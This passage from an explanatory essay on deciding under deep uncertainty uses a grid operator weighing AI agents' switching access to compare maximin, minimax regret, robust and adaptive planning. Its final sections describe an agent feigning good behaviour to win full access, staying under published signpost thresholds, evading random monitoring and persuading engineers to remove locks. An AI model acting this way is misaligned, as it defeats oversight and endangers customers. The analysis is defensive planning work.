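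Someone who needs time to respond has to set the level lower. Suppose the operator needs 20 months to retrain engineers and renegotiate the contract, and wants to finish before agents can complete tasks that take a person 400 hours. If the task length doubles every four months, it will double five times while the operator prepares, so the operator must start when the length reaches 400/2⁵ = 12.5 hours. This is close to METR's corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, so the operator should already have begun. If the length doubles every seven months instead, the operator can wait until it reaches about 55 hours.

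An earlier signpost also produces more false alarms. The operator can limit the wasted effort by starting with measures it would want anyway, such as keeping its engineers in practice at manual switching. Governments have a similar problem in deciding when to help displaced workers. Sarma and colleagues think governments can wait for observed changes in employment before spending much on this help, but they also say that retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years to set up, so governments have to start setting them up before those changes appear.

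If a rapid takeoff happened inside a company, outsiders might see no sign of it. The RAND report suggests that companies share data on automated research with regulators or independent evaluators, perhaps through a trusted consortium. Even then, a warning helps only if someone can still act on it. If nobody can alter the switching contract until its fifteenth year, a warning in the third year can't change that decision. A clause that lets the operator reduce an agent's access would make the warning useful.

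### Variables missing from the model

The £3 million covers only the unknown in the table, and an unlisted variable could still reverse the choice, as the intruder did. One remedy is to borrow from other people's models. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, an online essay, imagines a forecaster called Jane whose model contains a variable missing from the reader's. It suggests that the reader consider adding the variable, even if they disagree with Jane about its probability or effect. The reader could also keep the structure of Jane's model, put in their own probabilities and see the result.

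The conditional trees study offers some support for this. Questions about harms from AI made up 20 per cent of the interview set but only 7 per cent of the website set, so the experts interviewed raised possibilities that got little attention in the popular questions. However, the researchers found the 21 experts through their own networks and their funders, and 13 of the 21 put the risk of extinction above 10 per cent, so the experts may overlook the same things.

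The board can also work backwards from its table. Staged access leads no access by 36 points and full access by 31. A missing variable can reverse the choice only if it is large enough to overturn one of those leads, so the board can ask its engineers to look for variables that large.

One unknown that could change the decision is whether the neighbour will use agents, because the board earlier gave a joint blackout a 10 per cent chance if both operators used them. The blackout would cost £50 million, or 500 points. If the neighbour were certain to use agents, the expected loss would be 50 points for either kind of access, and no access would be best. No access becomes the better choice once the neighbour's chance of adopting agents passes 72 per cent. At even odds, staged access is worth 36 − 25 = 11 points. The board might be able to find out the neighbour's plans by telephoning. If it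 knew them before deciding, it would choose staged access only if the neighbour was staying with human crews, and the expected payoff would rise to 18 points. A reliable answer is therefore worth 7 points, or £700,000.

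## Choosing when probabilities are disputed

The board's expected payoffs depend on the probabilities it assigns to agents' behaviour: 0.6 that they always stay in scope, 0.3 that they mostly do and 0.1 that they seldom do. Suppose the members accept the original payoff table, without the neighbour and the intruder, but can't agree on these probabilities. They can still choose by using a rule that needs only the payoffs.

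### Worst payoffs and largest regrets

Under maximin, the board finds the worst payoff of each option and picks the option whose worst payoff is highest. The worst payoffs are −400 for full access, −60 for staged access and 0 for no access, so the board picks no access.

*Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state* (Bonanno, 2021) credits a second rule, minimax regret, to the statistician Leonard Savage. An option's regret in a given case is how far its outcome falls short of the best option's outcome in that case. The board finds each option's largest regret and picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

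| | Always in scope | Mostly | Seldom | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 0 | 70 | 400 | 400 |
| Staged access | 40 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| No access | 100 | 20 | 0 | 100 |

This time the board picks staged access. If it gave no access and agents always stayed in scope, it would miss a gain of 100, which maximin does not count.

Maximin can be absurdly cautious. If staged access gained £100 million in the two better cases and lost £1 in the worst, the board would still pick no access. The board's choice under maximin also depends on what it measures payoffs against. The table measures them relative to no access, which therefore scores 0 in every case. Suppose agents that always stay in scope become so popular that their data centres strain the network, lowering the operator's payoff by 100 points under every contract. The first column then becomes 0, −40 and −100. Staged access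 now has the best worst payoff, even though the differences between the contracts are the same as before.

Decision theorists compare such rules by listing conditions a good rule should meet, as the mathematician John Milnor did in *Games Against Nature* (1951). Lecture slides from TU Delft (2010) call the condition that maximin has just failed "bonus invariance". Minimax regret meets it because it calculates each regret by comparing payoffs within a single column.

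But minimax regret has a different weakness, which is that adding an option nobody would choose can change which option it picks. Suppose an engineer proposes a backup, a second control room with hand-operated switching that the operator could rent to its neighbours if agents turn out badly. Its payoff is −200 if agents always or mostly stay in scope, and 50 if they seldom do. No board member wants it, and neither rule picks it. But it raises the best payoff in the last case from 0 to 50, so the largest regret of staged access rises from 60 to 110. The largest regret of no access is still 100, so the board switches to no access.

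This violates a rule that *Decisions Under Ignorance*, a set of student exercises from the University of Washington, calls Chernoff's condition. If an option is the right choice from a list, it should still be right after some of the other options are removed. Here, "no access" is the choice from the four options but not from the original three.

The weakness matters because the board's list of options is almost certainly incomplete, and an unlisted option might change the choice. The board can at least work out how much such an option would have to earn. In this table, it can change the choice from staged access to no access only if it earns more than 40 points (£4 million) when agents seldom stay in scope. The board can ask its engineers whether anything would earn that much in that case.

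In *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, Halpern and Leung (2016) add that it isn't clear whether the list should include options that are no longer available. For example, the backup's builder might go bankrupt before the vote. The board will then pick no access if it keeps the backup on the list, and staged access if it doesn't.

In Bonanno's version of the rule, people who see only their own result regret a choice only if they know that another would have done better. A board that gives no access gets 0 in every case and never finds out how agents would have behaved, so it has no regret, and this version of the rule picks no access. People do seem to protect themselves from regret in this way. In a 1995 experiment that Bonanno describes, job recruits were more likely to accept a low offer if they would then never learn what their alternative was worth. But customers who wait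 longer for power lose just as much whether or not the board finds out, so a public body has good reason to stay with Savage's version.

For agents in the twelfth year, the board may be unable to name the cases, and then it can't calculate regrets. Suppose it knows only which consequences each option might have. Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis show in *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance* that the only rules that then meet two natural conditions depend just on each option's best and worst consequences. One such rule, proposed by the economist Leonid Hurwicz, ranks options by a weighted average of the two. On the board's figures, staged access beats no access if the best consequence gets more than half the weight, so the members would have to argue about that weight.

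### Testing a plan against many futures

In April 1982 a British task force was sailing to retake the Falkland Islands from Argentina. At RAND, sceptics of the organisation's combat simulations challenged the colleagues who championed them to predict how the war would go. Everyone knew which forces each side had, and the voyage left two months for the work. The colleagues declined, saying that the models were for insight. The sceptics doubted that anyone could gain much insight from a model whose predictions nobody trusted.

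Robust Decision Making, which RAND researchers developed from the 1990s, gives such models a different job. Analysts use them to find out when a plan would fail. For the operator, it might go like this:

1. The board proposes a plan, such as staged access, and defines failure, for example as a loss of more than £5 million.
2. Analysts give each uncertain quantity a plausible range and simulate the plan in 1,000 futures that combine the quantities in different ways. The plan fails in 120 of them.
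3. A program looks for a short description of the failures, a step called scenario discovery. It reports that 96 of the 120 failures are among the 110 futures in which the neighbour also uses agents and engineers need more than ten minutes to take back a line.
4. The board revises the plan by adding equipment that lets an engineer take back a shared line within a minute.
5. The analysts run the new plan through the same futures. It fails in only 30 but costs £400,000 more. The board compares the two plans and either chooses one or starts another round.

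In step 3, the program can start with all 1,000 futures and repeatedly trim a thin slice from the range of one quantity. Each time, it picks the slice whose removal most raises the share of failures among the remaining futures. The resulting description covers 80 per cent of the failures (96 of 120), and 87 per cent of the futures that fit it are failures (96 of 110). Further trimming might leave only failures but exclude most of the 120. This description gives a scenario based on the plan's failures, whereas a workshop chooses its axes before anyone has tested the plan.

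David Robalino and Robert Lempert published an early example in 2000. They compared a carbon tax with a combination of the tax and subsidies for clean technology. Their 1,611 futures matched the economic record from 1950 to 2000, but differed by up to a factor of ten in emissions by the middle of this century. The tax alone did best where new technology spread easily and climate damage was low, but the combination was nearly as good there and did best in all the other futures. The comparison covered only six of the model's 30 uncertain quantities. A program then searched the other 24 for a future that would contradict the conclusion and found none, but it could search only futures that the model could represent.

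Lempert wants analysts to work through these steps with the people the decision affects. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) reports that the US government and seven states used the method to look for ways to make the Colorado River's water supply less vulnerable. Researchers have done few studies of whether the method leads to better decisions.

### Plans that change course

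The operator could use an adaptive plan rather than fix an agent's access for fifteen years. The plan would set out a first step, the signposts to watch, and the changes to make if a signpost passes a set level. Flood planners in the Netherlands and New Zealand use a version called Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways. They draw their options like lines on a railway map, marking where each would stop working and which others they could switch to.

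Suppose the operator starts with staged access, learns by the end of the third year how agents behave, and then switches to the best option for that behaviour. If payoffs build up evenly over the fifteen years, this plan yields 92 points when agents always stay in scope (a fifth of 60 plus four-fifths of 100), 20 when they mostly do and −12 when they seldom do. Its largest regret is 12, compared with 60 for permanent staged access. At the board's original probabilities, its expected payoff is 60, compared with 36 for permanent staged access and 66 if the board knew from the start how agents would behave. Under maximin, the board would still choose no access, because the plan's worst payoff is −12 and the worst payoff from no access is 0.

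The plan relies on the engineers still being able to switch by hand in the third year, so the operator has to keep them in practice. It also relies on the board acting when a signpost passes its level. The rules of Robalino and Lempert's subsidy ended it for good once the technology had won a set share of the market, or had failed to reach a lower share after a set number of years.

### Preparing for AI crises

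Governments need to prepare for AI crises without knowing which will come. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for people spreading a disease while they had no symptoms, as many did with COVID-19. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to criticise governments that rank threats by likelihood and prepare for those at the top. It proposes adapting a method from defence, in which planners ask what a government must be able to do across many different crises.

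They choose scenarios for variety instead of likelihood. The scenarios fall into four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. For each class, they set three yes-or-no questions and look for a scenario to fit every combination of answers. For cyber threats, they ask whether anyone intends the harm, whether only a few actors have the capability and whether a person approves the decisive action. If several scenarios fit one combination, they take the most severe. The four classes have 32 combinations in total, and their library has 28 scenarios.

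They then list 65 capabilities, each combining an action with a target, such as containing a deployed AI system. For every scenario, a rater decides whether each capability is relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time and whether anything could replace it. The rater also grades its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales. A government can rank the capabilities by any rule it prefers, such as the share of scenarios in which each one helps without serious side effects.

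In a pilot, the researchers rated 13 of the 65 capabilities themselves, each at most twice. They judged that a government would usually have to prepare 12 of the 13 in advance. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most rules. The exception was a rule that counts only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis. Under that rule, containing a deployed system ranked top, qualifying in 32 per cent of the 28 scenarios, while mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so lacking any one of them could make the whole response fail.

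Mengesha and colleagues say that if most rules keep giving similar rankings, governments could act before they agree on likelihoods or on how much risk to accept. They could begin by naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis, which costs little. But the rules agree partly because four of the five require the same minimum effectiveness. The fifth requires more and gives a different ranking. Mengesha and colleagues themselves treat the ranking as tentative. The method doesn't show what a particular government can already do, or when it should start paying for what it lacks.

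### A direction without a destination

Members may also disagree about what outcomes are worth, and then they can't even agree on a payoff table. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, offer a way to give advice without settling such disputes. They assume that superintelligent AI is coming and ask how this should change people's priorities. If someone now gives a goal an emphasis of X, then in special circumstances Y they should give it an emphasis of

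f_Y(X).

The function f might add a fixed amount to X, so that everyone moves the same distance in the same direction. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to a vector field, which is like a map with an arrow at every point. Each person learns which way to move from where they stand, and they needn't all end up in the same place.

The board could apply the idea to training. One member wants engineers to practise manual switching for ten hours a year, and another wants fifty. If agents take over everyday switching, engineers will lose the practice they now get at work. Both members should then want more hours than before, even if they still disagree about the total.

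In one of their examples, a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would still share the risk from superintelligence. Anyone who cares about fairness should therefore give extra weight to sharing the benefits with everybody. In another example, the world economy grows to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, so 5 per cent of it could pay every person $40,000 a year. Even someone who cares only slightly about poverty would then have a strong reason to support such a payment. They argue that in such a rich world it would matter more that people's generosity didn't fall to zero than how generous they were on average.

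Bostrom and colleagues accept that the method works only if people with different values should change their priorities in similar ways. Otherwise f would be a long list with a separate answer for each set of values. They also say their list of goals is incomplete, and a reader complains in *Notes on Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* that they don't indicate how much of the full list they think they have found.

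Arrows can also conflict. One points toward governments that can act faster, and another toward enough continuity to keep power from becoming too concentrated. A law that let officials rewrite rules overnight would serve the first aim and might defeat the second, and the method doesn't assign weights to the two. It also doesn't avoid disputes about probability. A member who thinks superintelligence has a 1 per cent chance of arriving during the contract could accept every arrow but support very little change.

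### Probabilities by another route

Supporters of expected utility argue that robust planners use probabilities without admitting it:

1. To show that a plan is robust, someone has to choose the futures in which to test it.
2. A future that they leave out can't affect the result, as if its probability were zero.
3. If they count the futures in which the plan succeeds, each future has the same weight, and an event that appears in five of them counts five times.
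4. The planners are therefore using probabilities, and should state them so that other people can object.

When cases are weighted equally, the result can depend on how they are divided. In the board's table, staged access averages about 7 points across the three cases and does better than no access. If an analyst splits the last case in two, according to whether the agent or its supplier is at fault, staged access averages −10 and does worse, although nothing about the agents has changed. Real scenario sets can be lopsided too. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios of FEMA, the US emergency agency, were about terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities towards it. They concede that in their own unweighted library, the mix of scenarios "becomes the implicit weighting".

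Climate scientists had a similar argument over the Special Report on Emissions Scenarios, which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published in 2000. The report declined to say which scenarios were likely, on the grounds that probabilities would mislead people, partly because future emissions depend on how societies react to what they expect. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected that readers would then have to guess the probabilities for themselves. The effect of expectations on emissions is a good reason to distrust any single figure, but it doesn't answer Schneider's objection, because a government planning sea walls still has to decide how seriously to take the highest scenario.

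A better reply is that planners can introduce probabilities at the end, as a range. Suppose board members put the probability that agents seldom stay in scope at anywhere from 5 to 50 per cent, and all keep the odds of the other two cases at two to one. At 5 per cent, the expected payoff of no access is 41 points below that of staged access. At 50 per cent, no access is the best option, with staged access only 7 points below it and full access 175 points below it. If the board applies minimax regret to these expected payoffs, it picks staged access without having to agree on a probability.

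The range's upper limit of 50 per cent is open to question, but the board would switch to no access only if the range went above about 82 per cent. The objection is right that a set of futures carries weights, and planners should publish those weights. But the members don't have to agree on one probability when the same option is the most robust across all the figures they seriously defend. Someone who calculates expected utility also has to list the futures first, and can leave one out just as easily.

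### An agent that looks for the gaps

An agent, unlike a storm, might search for the weak point in a plan. The operator's revised plan fails in 30 of its 1,000 futures. If all 1,000 were equally likely, the plan would fail 3 per cent of the time. But an agent that wanted it to fail, and could bring about any one of the 30, would make it fail every time. Reducing the failures from 120 to 30 helps against such an agent only if the remaining ones are harder to bring about.

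Maximin makes more sense against an opponent, because the worst case is the one an opponent would choose. But the board can protect itself only against the worst case on its list, and an agent that plans better than the engineers may find a worse one.

Under the adaptive plan, an agent that would seldom stay in scope could also behave perfectly for three years, gain full access and then misuse it. The plan's payoff in that case would fall from −12 to −308 (a fifth of 60 minus four-fifths of 400). At the board's original probabilities, the plan's expected payoff would drop from 60 to about 30, which is less than permanent staged access earns.

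The operator could instead use the signposts to revoke an agent's access after bad behaviour, but never to extend it beyond staged access after good behaviour. This plan has an expected payoff of about 41 if bad agents reveal themselves within three years, and about 38 if they hide for three years and nobody stops them afterwards. If agents are honest, the operator gives up much of what it could have gained from full access.

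Publishing a plan may also help an opponent. Mengesha and colleagues think governments should accept this risk, because their register describes what governments do, not how to attack them, and an adversary could work out the gaps anyway. This argument is less convincing for signposts, because an agent that knows a signpost's exact level can stay just below it.

The operator can keep some of its checks unpredictable. Suppose its engineers can closely watch only four of the 40 switches at a time. If they always watch the same four, an agent can misuse the other 36 unseen. If they choose four at random every hour, they have a 10 per cent chance of seeing any one out-of-scope command, and an 88 per cent chance of seeing at least one of 20 given in different hours. This works even against an agent that plans better than the engineers do, provided it can't predict or influence the choice. But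 an agent that needs only one command to black out a hospital would still have a 90 per cent chance of giving it unseen. To prevent that, the operator needs the mechanical lock on the hospital's switch, and must make sure the agent can't persuade an engineer to remove the lock.
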